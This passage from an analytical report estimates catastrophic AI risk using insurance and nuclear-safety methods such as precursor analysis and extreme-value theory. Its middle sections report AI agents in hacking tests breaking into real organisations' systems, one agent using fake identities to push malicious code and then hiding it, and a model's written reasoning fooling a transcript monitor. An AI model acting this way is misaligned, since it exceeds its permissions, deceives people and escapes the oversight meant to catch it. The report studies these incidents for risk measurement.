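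The 0.3 weight is hard to choose because two models with no catastrophes provide no information about how much their catastrophe rates differ. Where failures are common, analysts can measure that difference by comparing the rates of successive versions. Waymo has had enough injury crashes for analysts to try this. For catastrophes, an analyst could estimate the weight from ordinary errors, assuming that catastrophic risk changes from version to version in the same way.

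That assumption fails when a new model can do something its predecessor could not. If the old model couldn't help anyone make a biological weapon, its record on that risk would be clean after a thousand queries or a trillion. That record should therefore have zero weight in estimating the new model's risk, even if both models made the same number of mistakes in tax returns.

This problem arises in a milder form when self-driving cars move to new places. Analysts have objected that Waymo's data come only from urban roads the company had already mapped (Quartz, 2026). In July 2026, Waymo was preparing to run without human specialists in four more cities and had begun testing its software in a new type of car. In August it announced that it would soon test driverless cars on motorways in Dallas. Its record on city streets is relevant to motorway driving, but a mile driven at 30 miles per hour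 should count as less than a full mile of evidence about driving at 70.

### Whether survivors see too clean a record

A clean record can also mislead about catastrophes that would leave nobody to record them. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people who use Earth's history to estimate how often disasters such as asteroid impacts occur will underestimate the frequency of the most destructive ones, because anyone able to study that history must live on a planet where observers survived.

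Suppose 1,000 inhabited planets each have a 50% chance of a giant impact, and half of all impacts kill everyone on the planet. About 500 planets suffer an impact, and 250 of them lose all their inhabitants. Of the 750 planets that still have observers, 250 have an impact in their past. The survivors therefore find impacts on a third of their planets, although half of the original planets had one. If every impact killed everyone, the survivors would find no impacts.

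Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that some events could not appear in our past but denies that this biases estimates from the historical record. Treating survival as evidence too shows how that could be right. Imagine 1,000 planets with a 50% chance of an impact that kills everyone and 1,000 more with a 1% chance. About 500 of the first group survive and 990 of the second. All the surviving planets have clean records, but 66% of them are the safer kind. Someone on a surviving planet who initially thought the two kinds equally likely should therefore favour the safer kind by about two to one. A distant astronomer who watched one of these planets and saw no impact would reach the same conclusion, so the survivor's record needs no special correction.

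This reasoning depends on counting one's own survival as evidence. Someone who took survival for granted before comparing the two kinds of planet would still give the two kinds even odds. Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence.

Turchin (2022), who accepts the anthropic shadow, thinks that even so, Earth probably has millions of habitable years left. Turchin's main worry in the paper, *A Pin and a Balloon*, is that a sterilising catastrophe could be long overdue, so an unexpectedly small human action might trigger it.

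Thomas describes the events in question as ones that permanently wipe out life on Earth. Few of the AI catastrophes that insurers and regulators consider would do that. An AI-assisted attack that killed a million people, or a failure that shut down thousands of hospitals, would leave billions of people to record it. The dispute therefore matters mainly for human extinction, for instance through loss of control or an engineered pandemic.

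Ordinary survivorship bias can affect records of smaller catastrophes. If a huge AI loss bankrupts an insurer, that insurer may stop contributing to a shared claims pool, and the pool's remaining records will understate losses. An analyst can correct for this by tracking down the failed insurer's records.

Even for extinction, the dispute over whether survival counts as evidence makes little difference while the AI record is so short. If Thomas is right that it does, three years without a catastrophe favour a yearly extinction rate of 1% over one of 10% by 1.3 to 1, the same as for any other catastrophe. Starting from even odds, that raises the probability of the 1% rate to 57%. If survival is not evidence, the probability stays at 50%.

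## Whether small harms and near misses have the same causes as disasters

A few years without a catastrophe reveal little about its probability, but the record of smaller harms grows every month. Those harms can help estimate that probability only if they have the same causes as catastrophes, and chance or the last remaining safeguard determines how bad each event becomes. For example, a brick that falls from a scaffold may hit the pavement or a passer-by. The cause is the same either way, so a builder can learn something about the chance of a death by counting bricks on the pavement, but not by counting cut fingers, which have different causes.

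The brick on the pavement is a near miss, also called a precursor, meaning an event in which only some of the conditions for a disaster were present.

### The accident triangle

The idea that minor accidents predict major ones comes from insurance. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers Insurance Company, estimated in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Later writers drew this ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many safety managers concluded that preventing the accidents at the bottom would reduce deaths in proportion.

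Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because attempts to find the underlying records have failed, according to *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) by Fred Manuele, a safety consultant. Heinrich also counted as "major" any injury reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner, so the top of the triangle included many injuries that were far from fatal. In 1969 Frank Bird, who worked for another insurer, analysed about 1.7 million accident reports and got a different ratio, with 10 minor injuries and 600 near misses for each serious injury.

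Small and large losses do not always change in proportion, as they would if the ratio between them were fixed. In American workers' compensation, claims under $2,000 became 34% less frequent between 1999 and 2003, while claims over $50,000 became only 7% less frequent, according to National Council on Compensation Insurance figures cited by Manuele. In Finnish construction, Saloniemi and Oksanen found in *Accidents and fatal accidents* (1998) that years with fewer accidents tended to have more deaths, though changes in reporting could explain part of that.

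The ratio shifts because the bottom of the triangle mixes accidents that could easily become disasters with many that almost never would. In 2011 the consultancies BST and Mercer ORC reviewed injuries at seven large companies and judged that only about a fifth could plausibly have caused a death or a life-changing injury. Suppose a factory has 1,000 minor accidents a year. Of these, 990 are slips or cuts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a disaster. The other ten are gas leaks, each with a one-in-1,000 chance.

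disasters per year = (990 × 0.000001) + (10 × 0.001) ≈ 0.011

If the factory halves its slips and cuts, total accidents fall by almost half, but the chance of a disaster falls by less than 5%. If it halves its gas leaks instead, total accidents fall by only 0.5%, but the chance of a disaster falls by 45%. A manager who tracked only total accidents would therefore reward the change that does less to prevent a disaster.

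### Texas City

BP made this mistake at its Texas City refinery. On March 23, 2005, operators restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid erupted from a vent stack, the vapour ignited, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery's injury rate in 2004 had been the lowest in its history. BP had treated that rate as a sign that the plant was safe. But injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and strains, and the precautions that prevent those injuries, such as wearing gloves and holding handrails, do not prevent a tower from being overfilled.

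The refinery did have a relevant record of near misses. Between 1994 and 2004, the same vent system was involved in eight serious incidents. In six of them, it released a cloud of flammable vapour at or near ground level that did not ignite. These incidents should have worried the managers far more than a low rate of minor injuries reassured them.

The best reply to Heinrich's critics is that his original ratio described 330 accidents "of the same kind", not all the accidents in a workplace. Wright and van der Schaaf (2004), in *Accident versus near miss causation*, point out that people often confuse a fixed ratio with shared causes, although accidents and near misses can share causes without occurring in a fixed ratio. They sorted British railway incidents by cause and compared near misses, damage and injuries. Only three of 21 causes appeared in significantly different proportions. So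 near misses can be informative about causes within one industry and one kind of event, even where nobody knows the ratio.

### Applying the test to AI harms

For AI, a practical version of the test is whether removing the cause of a small harm would also make a particular catastrophe less likely. Applying it requires a record of causes. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) assigns each of 499 public incidents to one or more of 14 causes, such as malicious use, hallucination or the failure of a safeguard. Most incidents came from how people used the system, and most of the harm fell on people who had not used it.

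Li and colleagues assumed the worst when a report left the outcome unclear, so their data can't show whether small and large harms share causes. For example, they coded a case in which a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down as if the decision had been wrong. Assuming the worst is reasonable for a list of possible harms, but comparing causes across levels of severity requires knowing what actually happened.

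Most AI catastrophes would not have the same causes as invented legal citations, which happen when a model makes up a plausible case and a lawyer files it without looking it up. A model that never invented a citation could still escape its operators' control or help someone build a weapon. The most similar catastrophe would be many people relying on the same wrong answer, such as hospitals that all take a faulty drug dose from one model. Both involve unchecked trust in a fluent answer, so the citation cases are some evidence of how often professionals skip the check. But patients rarely check their doses, so a faulty dose is less likely to be noticed than a false citation, which the opposing lawyer has every reason to look up.

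In deepfake fraud, the criminal's motive matters most. Someone who clones a voice to steal money has no reason to kill the victim, however large the fraud. A count of such crimes is therefore a poor guide to how many people would use AI to kill on a large scale. But the same safeguards may apply to both kinds of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes scams and biological misuse among seven areas in which the company disrupted operations between December 2025 and August 2026. If a fraudster gets past the checks on accounts, someone planning a biological attack might too. Frauds committed with deepfake programs that run on the criminal's own computer don't face such checks, so they provide no information about safeguards either.

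When a chatbot encourages a user's self-harm, the apparent cause is that the model goes along with a distressed person instead of challenging them. Mengesha and colleagues note that many of the people in the reported suicide cases had confided in a chatbot over thousands of messages. Bad luck would not turn one such conversation into mass deaths, but a new version of the model could cause them if it made the fault worse for every user at once. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. The risk of a catastrophe with this cause therefore depends less on the number of individual cases than on how far an update can spread before anyone notices.

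Coding agents can delete data for at least two reasons. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database when it was supposed to change nothing. An agent may do this because it has misread the state of the system. That is an ordinary error, and it becomes a disaster mainly if thousands of copies make it at the same time. Or the agent may recognize that it has been told not to make changes and make them anyway to finish the job, which is closer to loss of control. The customer loses the same files in either case, and a claims file would probably describe both as data loss.

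Incidents in which an agent exceeds its permissions come closest to sharing a cause with a catastrophe. The agent crosses a boundary set by its operator because the boundary blocks its goal. Loss of control would begin the same way, but the agent would also have to keep going when people tried to stop it, and succeed. It therefore matters how many barriers stand between the first violation and loss of control.

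### Precursor analysis

Nuclear engineers developed a method for studying whether near misses have the same causes as disasters. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The reactor was at 9% power, and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. In March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the reactor was near full power. The operators left the backup valve open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

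Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme that looks for events like the one at Davis-Besse. An analyst starts from the real event and takes everything that failed as given. The next step is to list the barriers that still stood between the event and a damaged core, and estimate the chance that each would have failed:

P(disaster | event) = P(barrier 1 fails | event) × P(barrier 2 fails | event, barrier 1 failed) × …

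The commission counts an event as a precursor if the resulting probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

Suppose an AI agent breaks into an outside company's system while carrying out a task. Three barriers remain: the agent may stop of its own accord, a monitor may block it, or the company may notice. If each fails one time in ten, whatever the others do, the chance of escalation is

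0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 1,000

With four such break-ins a year, the chance of a disaster is about 0.4% a year. Now suppose that whatever leads the agent to carry on also tends to fool the monitor and hide the intrusion. When the agent does not stop, the monitor fails half the time, and when both have failed, the company misses the intrusion 40% of the time:

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1 in 50

The same four break-ins now imply a chance of about 8% a year. An incident log would be identical in both cases. Counting the break-ins more carefully might change the estimate by a factor of two, but the dependence between the barriers changes it by a factor of 20.

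An analyst would need to see about 148 break-ins without a disaster to rule out, with 95% confidence, a 1-in-50 chance that a break-in leads to one. At four break-ins a year, that would take 37 years. Testing barriers one at a time is much quicker. A hundred trials are enough to distinguish a monitor that fails one time in ten from one that fails half the time. But the trials must use cases in which the agent has already failed to stop, because the analyst needs to know how often the monitor fails in those cases.

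The method also needs a first step that has already happened somewhere, so it gives no estimate for a disaster that begins in a way nobody has seen.

### Models that entered real systems

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed events that suit this kind of analysis. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents found in 141,006 runs. In these incidents, Claude models were given an exercise in hacking an invented company and told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The models broke into the real systems of three organisations. One took credentials and reached a database of live records, and another published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

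In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, that it had missed in its first search. The four incidents involved four models and seven runs, all in exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for a break-in by one of Meta's models, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Google then confirmed that Gemini had entered three real companies' systems in May, also in a test that Irregular ran, according to Sabin (2026), *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

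The number of precursors varies by source. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* treats the later disclosures as the same underlying issue that Anthropic first reported, in which the invented company's name happened to match a real web domain. The OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in a single monitor entry, while the AI Incident Database has separate entries for Meta's case and at least one of Anthropic's. The companies' own figures add up to eight: four at Anthropic, one at Meta and three at Google.

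Each of these counts could be right for a different barrier. The cases that trace back to one faulty exercise amount to little more than one observation of how often a test environment fails to contain a model, however many companies used the exercise. But every run counts as evidence of what a model does after it gets out, because the model could have stopped or continued in each one.

### Configuration error or misalignment

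Whether these incidents share a cause with a loss-of-control disaster depends on which of two faults an analyst treats as the cause. If the cause was the open connection, the incidents are like someone forgetting to lock a laboratory door and have little to do with loss of control. If it was the models' conduct once outside, the incidents resemble loss of control more closely.

In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. By September it had changed its mind, and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that its targets were real, and for recklessness in pursuing the task.

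The evidence for this came mostly from replaying the incidents. Researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the harmful software, from points partway through its run and edited what it could see. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Unlike Mythos 5, it became much less likely to attack when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it to.

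Google says its cases caused no damage and do not count as misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Its model stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, so these cases may well differ from Anthropic's. But Anthropic said something similar before it looked more closely. A database that recorded the companies' first explanations would have classified all the incidents as configuration errors.

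A separate British case weakens the open connection as an explanation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave them internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. If internet access were enough to cause this behaviour, the models should have differed less.

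The gap is less certain than it looks from those numbers, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages with accounts and materials for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them. AISI treats the 19 actions as a few connected behaviours, mainly from one agent.

That agent also went further towards loss of control than any model in Anthropic's four incidents. It invented identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, and when someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic found no concealment in its four incidents, and no model with aims beyond the exercise. The British agent was also still trying to solve the problem AISI had set. These incidents are therefore evidence only about the danger from agents that won't give up a task, which is different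 from the danger from agents with plans of their own.

### Which barriers held

In two of Anthropic's three original incidents, no barrier outside the model stopped the attack before it did damage. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing, so neither could have made an insurance claim. The public software library removed the harmful package within an hour, but by then a security company's system had installed it and exposed credentials that the model used.

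The third incident ended when an unreleased research model identified its target as real and stopped. In July Anthropic took some encouragement from this, because the model was the most recent of the three. But in most replays from the same point, the model continued its attack, and Anthropic now says the good ending may have been luck. Because AI developers can rerun a model hundreds of times, analysts can measure how likely a near miss was to end in harm, which the single event can't show. Few other fields allow this. Nuclear engineers, for example, can't restart a reactor from the minute before the operators noticed the valve.

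All the tests ran without the safeguards used on released models, because they were meant to measure what the models could do. Anthropic therefore checked afterwards which safeguards would have caught the first three incidents.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against hacking on released models | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Check on each action in Anthropic's coding product | 66% of actions blocked | 55% blocked | 7% blocked |
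| Monitor that reads transcripts afterwards | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% flagged | Flagged, but only because the model wrote about the harm |

The filters flagged the instructions alone, which described a hacking exercise, but they also flagged more than 40% of each model's turns when given only the actions. For attacks like these, released models therefore have a strong safeguard that the test versions lacked. The filters would matter less for an agent that exceeded its permissions in a way that did not look like hacking.

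The 1% in the last row is the most worrying figure in the table. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning, leaving only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of cases. The faulty reasoning that led the model to continue also led the monitor to miss what it was doing. This is the dependence between barriers that turned 1 in 1,000 into 1 in 50 in the invented example. An analyst who tested the monitor on ordinary misbehaviour and multiplied its failure rate by the model's would have greatly underestimated the risk.

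In the British case, people were the last barrier. A maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public, suspicious of it, opened it in an isolated environment. AISI says the margin was narrow in several instances and depended on human vigilance. AISI's own alarm came from general network security because nobody had built monitoring for the exercise.

### Whether small lapses predict large ones

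Anthropic's assessment also contains a rough test of the accident triangle for AI, using two measures that are available for four models. The first is how often, late in training, a model recognised a rule, argued its way around it and broke it, for instance by deciding that nobody would check. The second is the number of runs in simulated versions of the hacking exercise in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

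| Model | Training episodes with a mild lapse | Simulated runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.6% | 21% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.0% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 33% |

Mythos 5 had the fewest mild lapses of the four models but was by far the worst in the simulation, so ranking the models by mild lapses would have made it look the safest. These results show no sign of a fixed ratio between mild and severe forms, but four models are too few to establish a pattern, and Anthropic trained them on different mixtures of tasks, which affects the first column. Anthropic says only that the relation between the two forms is unclear.

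A narrower kind of lapse was a somewhat better predictor. In certain computer tasks, Mythos 5 was more likely than most other recent models to excuse a reckless or dishonest act on the grounds that the website was fake, which is much closer to what it did on the real internet. At the end of training, its rate was 0.14%, compared with 0.02% for Mythos 5.1. But Opus 5 had a rate of 0.21% and behaved far better than Mythos 5 in the simulation. Counting lapses whose causes are closer to those of serious incidents seems to improve prediction, as it did on the British railways, but not enough to forecast which model will cause the next incident.

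The percentages for severe actions are not forecasts either, because an automated tester was actively trying to provoke the models. The rates would probably be lower in a fixed test. Every model that acted harmfully had also written that the situation was fake in some way, which was correct because it was a simulation. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If awareness explains it, the improvement might disappear outside the test.

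### Counting misbehaviour outside planned tests

Published rates of this sort of behaviour differ enormously. Irregular puts its incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's original three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI's figure is 10 in 122, or about 1 in 12. Much of the difference comes from how much opportunity the models had to misbehave. AISI gave every agent an open connection, and an error in some of its instructions made the task look impossible to complete without going out of bounds. In most of the runs in the other two counts, the model probably had neither the means nor a reason to go out of bounds.

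The largest search so far covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. Anthropic first used software to look for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is good evidence that Anthropic has not overlooked many break-ins of the same kind. It is weaker evidence about other misbehaviour, because the first stage would have missed an agent that destroyed files without using the internet. The second stage also relied on a model to judge other models' transcripts, and a model's written excuses had already misled one monitor.

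None of these figures is a rate for ordinary customers. METR's Frontier Risk Report documented dozens more agent incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Without the number of tasks the agents carried out, that total shows only that such incidents happen at several companies. METR also wants companies to log these incidents systematically and investigate the root causes of the most serious ones. A few dozen thorough investigations would help more in testing whether small incidents and disasters have the same causes than thousands of entries that record no cause.

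Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses, although mature high-risk industries routinely monitor theirs. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already occurred, so a company may have nothing to report if its agent tries to plant malicious code in public software but an alert maintainer rejects it.

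## Extrapolating from recorded losses with extreme-value theory

Even if small and large losses have the same causes, an analyst still has to estimate how much rarer the large ones are. Flood engineers do the same when they design a dyke to withstand water higher than any gauge has recorded. They use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample and extrapolates beyond them.

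The theory's main result concerns losses above a high threshold. Suppose that losses are independent and all come from one unchanging distribution. As the threshold rises, the sizes of the losses above it come closer to a single family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution, almost regardless of what the original distribution looked like. (Its upper tail has to be fairly regular, but this is true of nearly all the continuous distributions in textbooks.) An analyst can therefore model the largest losses without a model of all the small ones. The formula is

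P(loss > y, given that it exceeds u) = (1 + ξ(y − u) ÷ β)^(−1/ξ)

Here u is the threshold and β is the scale, an amount in dollars that reflects how far losses above the threshold typically exceed it. The shape, ξ, determines how quickly the probability of larger losses falls far out in the tail. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exponential, and very large losses are extremely rare. If ξ is negative, losses cannot exceed u − β/ξ. With a threshold of $1 million, a scale of $2 million and a shape of −0.5, for example, the maximum loss is $5 million.

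If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and its tail index is 1/ξ. Far above the threshold, each tenfold increase in size makes losses 10^(1/ξ) times rarer, which is 100 times for a tail index of 2, ten times for 1, and about three times for 0.5. The names vary between papers. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022), for instance, calls ξ the tail index and 1/ξ the shape. Papers on power laws often give the exponent 1/ξ + 1 instead.

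### When the average is infinite

If the tail index is 1 or less, the distribution has an infinite mean. Every individual loss is still finite, but the average of the recorded losses never settles. It tends to keep rising as the record gets longer, because eventually a loss arrives that is large enough to outweigh most of what came before.

The invented insurer at the start of the report shows why the boundary is at 1. Its losses became ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, so the $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million losses each added $18 million to the total. If that pattern continued forever, every further tenfold step would add $18 million, and the total would have no limit. With an index below 1, each step adds more than the one before.

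In practice, something always limits the size of a loss, but when the tail index is low, the average depends on where that limit is. For losses that start at $1 million and have a tail index of 0.8, the average is about $8.6 million if no loss can exceed $100 million, and about $46 million if the limit is $100 billion. With an index of 1.2, the average never exceeds $6 million, however high the limit.

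Sharing losses can also make very large bills more likely. Suppose 100 insurers each carry one independent risk with a tail index of 0.8 and agree to split every loss equally. Each insurer's chance of a very large bill rises to about 2.5 times its original value, because a disaster at any of the 100 now reaches all of them, and dividing the loss by 100 does not shrink it enough to compensate. With an index of 2, the same agreement would cut that chance to about a hundredth of its original value. *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk* (Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) discusses how infinite means affect diversification in banks' models.

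### Choosing a threshold, fitting and checking

The theory guarantees a good fit only as the threshold rises towards the top of the distribution, and it does not specify how high the threshold must be. A low threshold includes ordinary losses that do not follow the curve, while a high one leaves too few to fit. Analysts usually try several thresholds and look for a range where the estimated shape stays about the same.

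Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used an algorithm to pick the threshold at which the fitted curve came closest to the data. For deadly terrorist attacks, the best threshold was ten deaths. When they repeated the procedure on random resamples of the same attacks, 48% gave a threshold of nine or ten deaths, but 15% gave four or five, and these lower thresholds produced a noticeably heavier tail.

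The next step is to fit the curve. If losses above the threshold follow an exact power law, the standard estimate is simple:

tail index = number of losses ÷ sum of ln(loss ÷ threshold)

Suppose five losses exceed a threshold of $1 million, at $1.2 million, $1.5 million, $2 million, $4 million and $10 million. The natural logarithms of their ratios to the threshold add up to 4.97, so the estimated tail index is 5 ÷ 4.97, or about 1.0. If the largest loss had been $100 million, the estimate would have been 0.69. Losses above $1 billion would then be about 115 times rarer than losses above $1 million, instead of about 1,000 times.

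To check the fit, an analyst can simulate many sets of losses from the fitted curve and see how often they differ from it more than the real data do. If this happens in fewer than about 10% of the simulations, the curve is a poor description. Passing the test doesn't establish that the curve is right, because other curves may pass too.

A power law fitted to recorded losses can greatly overstate the probability of much larger ones if the losses actually follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for insurance losses. *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (Shevchenko and Peters, 2013) uses one such distribution as an example. Its largest 1% of losses look like a power law with an index of about 1.5, and a hundred losses of that size would rarely be enough to tell the two apart. But the log-normal falls faster at more extreme losses, so for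 a loss 1,000 times the cutoff for the top 1%, the fitted power law gives a probability about 100 times too high.

### The return period of a $100 billion loss

Suppose that AI causes 100 losses a year above $1 million, and that the tail index is 1. A loss of $100 billion is 100,000 times the threshold, so

losses of at least $100 billion per year = 100 × 100,000^(−1) = 0.001

The return period is 1,000 years, but the least reliable input to this calculation is the tail index. When the index is estimated from 100 losses, its standard error is the index divided by √100, or 0.1 here, so an estimate of 1 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.2.

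| Size of loss | Return period if the index is 0.8 | If it is 1.0 | If it is 1.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $10 million | 3 weeks | 5 weeks | 8 weeks |
| $100 million | 5 months | 1 year | 2.5 years |
| $1 billion | 2.5 years | 10 years | 40 years |
| $10 billion | 16 years | 100 years | 630 years |
| $100 billion | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |

The largest of 100 such losses would typically be around $100 million. At that size, the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of about six. At $100 billion they differ by a factor of 100, because the error in the index multiplies the gap between them with every tenfold step beyond the data.

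Ten years of data at the same rate would provide 1,000 losses and narrow the range for a $100 billion loss to between about 480 and 2,100 years. But the standard error of 0.1 assumes that losses follow an exact power law from $1 million upwards, and it about doubles if the analyst has to estimate the scale as well as the shape.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The 100 losses also have to be independent. *Bank Capital for Operational Risk* (Ames, Schuermann and Scott, 2015) gives the example of careless mortgage lending before the 2008 financial crisis, a widespread practice that led to many separate legal claims. If the 100 AI losses came from 25 faults, each of which cost four companies about the same amount, they would provide only as much information about the index as 25 independent losses. The standard error would be 0.2, and the range for a $100 billion loss would run from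 10 to 100,000 years.

A return period also assumes that losses keep arriving at the same rate. If the number of AI losses doubled every year and the distribution of their sizes stayed the same, a loss with an initial return period of 1,000 years would occur, on average, within about ten years. Analysts can adjust for this fairly easily if the frequency changes but the size distribution doesn't. Encouragingly, in Clauset and Woodard's data, the share of deadly attacks that killed at least ten people stayed at around 8% while the number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

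The shape of the tail could also change as AI agents gain access to bank accounts or power stations. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) found that both the frequency and the severity of cyber losses changed considerably over time. *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (2024) combines the generalized Pareto method with a regression that lets a distribution's parameters vary with the circumstances of a loss. But each parameter that varies takes more data to estimate, and large losses are scarce.

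Missing losses have little effect on the index if losses of all sizes are equally likely to be missing, because the index depends on the proportions of large and small losses. But newspapers report large losses more often than small ones. If a quarter of $1 million losses and all $1 billion losses entered the record, and the share rose steadily in between, the estimated index would be about 0.2 too low. A true index of 1.2 would be estimated as 1.0, making the tail seem heavier than it is. Claims data have the opposite bias because policy limits cap the largest claims. Banks dealt with selective reporting by pooling their records. According to Ames and colleagues, the largest pool requires members to report every loss above €20,000 and held about 350,000 losses by 2015. To protect its members, the pool removes almost every detail, so a bank often cannot tell whether another bank's loss could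 have happened to it.

The final assumption is that losses larger than any on record follow the same pattern as the recorded ones. The extrapolation would be too pessimistic if losses have a ceiling, since a firm cannot lose more files than it has and an outage cannot hit more companies than exist. A separate mechanism for large losses, such as the use of AI in a biological attack, could make the extrapolation far too optimistic.

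Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, describes a simple model in which damage stays at or near zero until some property of an AI system, perhaps its computing power or its autonomy, crosses a critical value, then jumps. Under strong assumptions, the damage beyond that point follows a generalized Pareto curve. They require either that damage grows without limit close to the critical value or that the property itself sometimes takes extremely large values, and Perrier has no measurements of AI systems to support either. But if AI did behave this way, losses recorded before the crossing would all be close to zero, and no fit to them could reveal the tail beyond it.

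### Banks and the 1-in-1,000-year loss

Public AI databases do not yet allow a fair test of extreme-value theory, because they rarely record the size of a loss and RiskNet's power law describes press coverage. Banks tested the method for a long time under Basel II, a set of international rules on bank capital that let large banks use their own models to decide how much capital to hold against operational risk. Operational risk covers losses from failed processes, people and systems and from outside events. These include losses from fraud, lawsuits and software failures, so operational losses are quite similar to many AI losses.

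The capital had to cover the 99.9th percentile of a bank's yearly losses, a level the bank would expect to exceed once in 1,000 years. According to Ames and colleagues, many banks had only 10 to 15 years of data.

Shevchenko and Peters calculated how much data a bank would need to estimate that figure directly, without assuming a curve. For the log-normal distribution mentioned above, estimating the 99.9th percentile of single losses to within 10% takes 140,986 losses. The rules concerned the total for a year, which takes more data to estimate. A bank with ten losses a year would need about a million losses, or 100,000 years of records. *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010) points out that even with 5,000 losses, five freak losses are enough to make a direct estimate meaningless, because only five lie above the 99.9th percentile.

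Banks therefore had to assume a curve, and they could not determine from the data which one to use. Ames and colleagues show the result for one type of loss at an unnamed American bank. Several versions of the fitted curve matched the losses almost equally well but implied that the bank needed $500 million, $1 billion or $5 billion of capital.

The largest one or two losses largely determined a bank's capital estimate, even when they had happened at other banks. Fines on banks that had rigged LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, could drive the capital requirements of banks that had no part in setting it. The category in which a bank filed a large loss also mattered, since the same loss could leave one category's model unchanged but multiply the output of another's. The Binance theft would pose the same problem for a model of AI losses. Each new record loss raised the estimates, so required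 capital tended to go up after a disaster, even if banks had since fixed its cause.

In *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data* (2009), Cope, Mignola and colleagues examined whether banks could meet the 99.9% standard with the data then available, their own or other banks'. They judged many of the problems "insurmountable" and proposed changing the rules. The Basel Committee moved in that direction in 2016. In its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk*, it proposed abolishing the internal models on the grounds that they were complex and hard to compare between banks, and had undermined confidence in capital ratios. The final version followed in December 2017, according to the Institute of Operational Risk. The committee's reasons concern comparability more than statistics, but one would expect results to vary widely between banks when several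 answers fit the same data.

The replacement is a formula based mainly on a bank's income, with an adjustment for its past losses. Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope, three of the four people who had found the old problems insurmountable, objected to it in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* (2016). They calculated that required capital could differ by at most 50% between two banks of similar size with very different loss records, whereas under internal models it would have differed by a factor of more than 30. In their simulations, the formula gave some banks enough capital for only a 1-in-100-year loss and others enough for a 1-in-a-million-year loss. They also found that a simple internal model gave steadier results than the formula, but the comparison favored the model because the simulated losses came from the same type of curve that the model then fitted, while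 real banks did not know which type was right.

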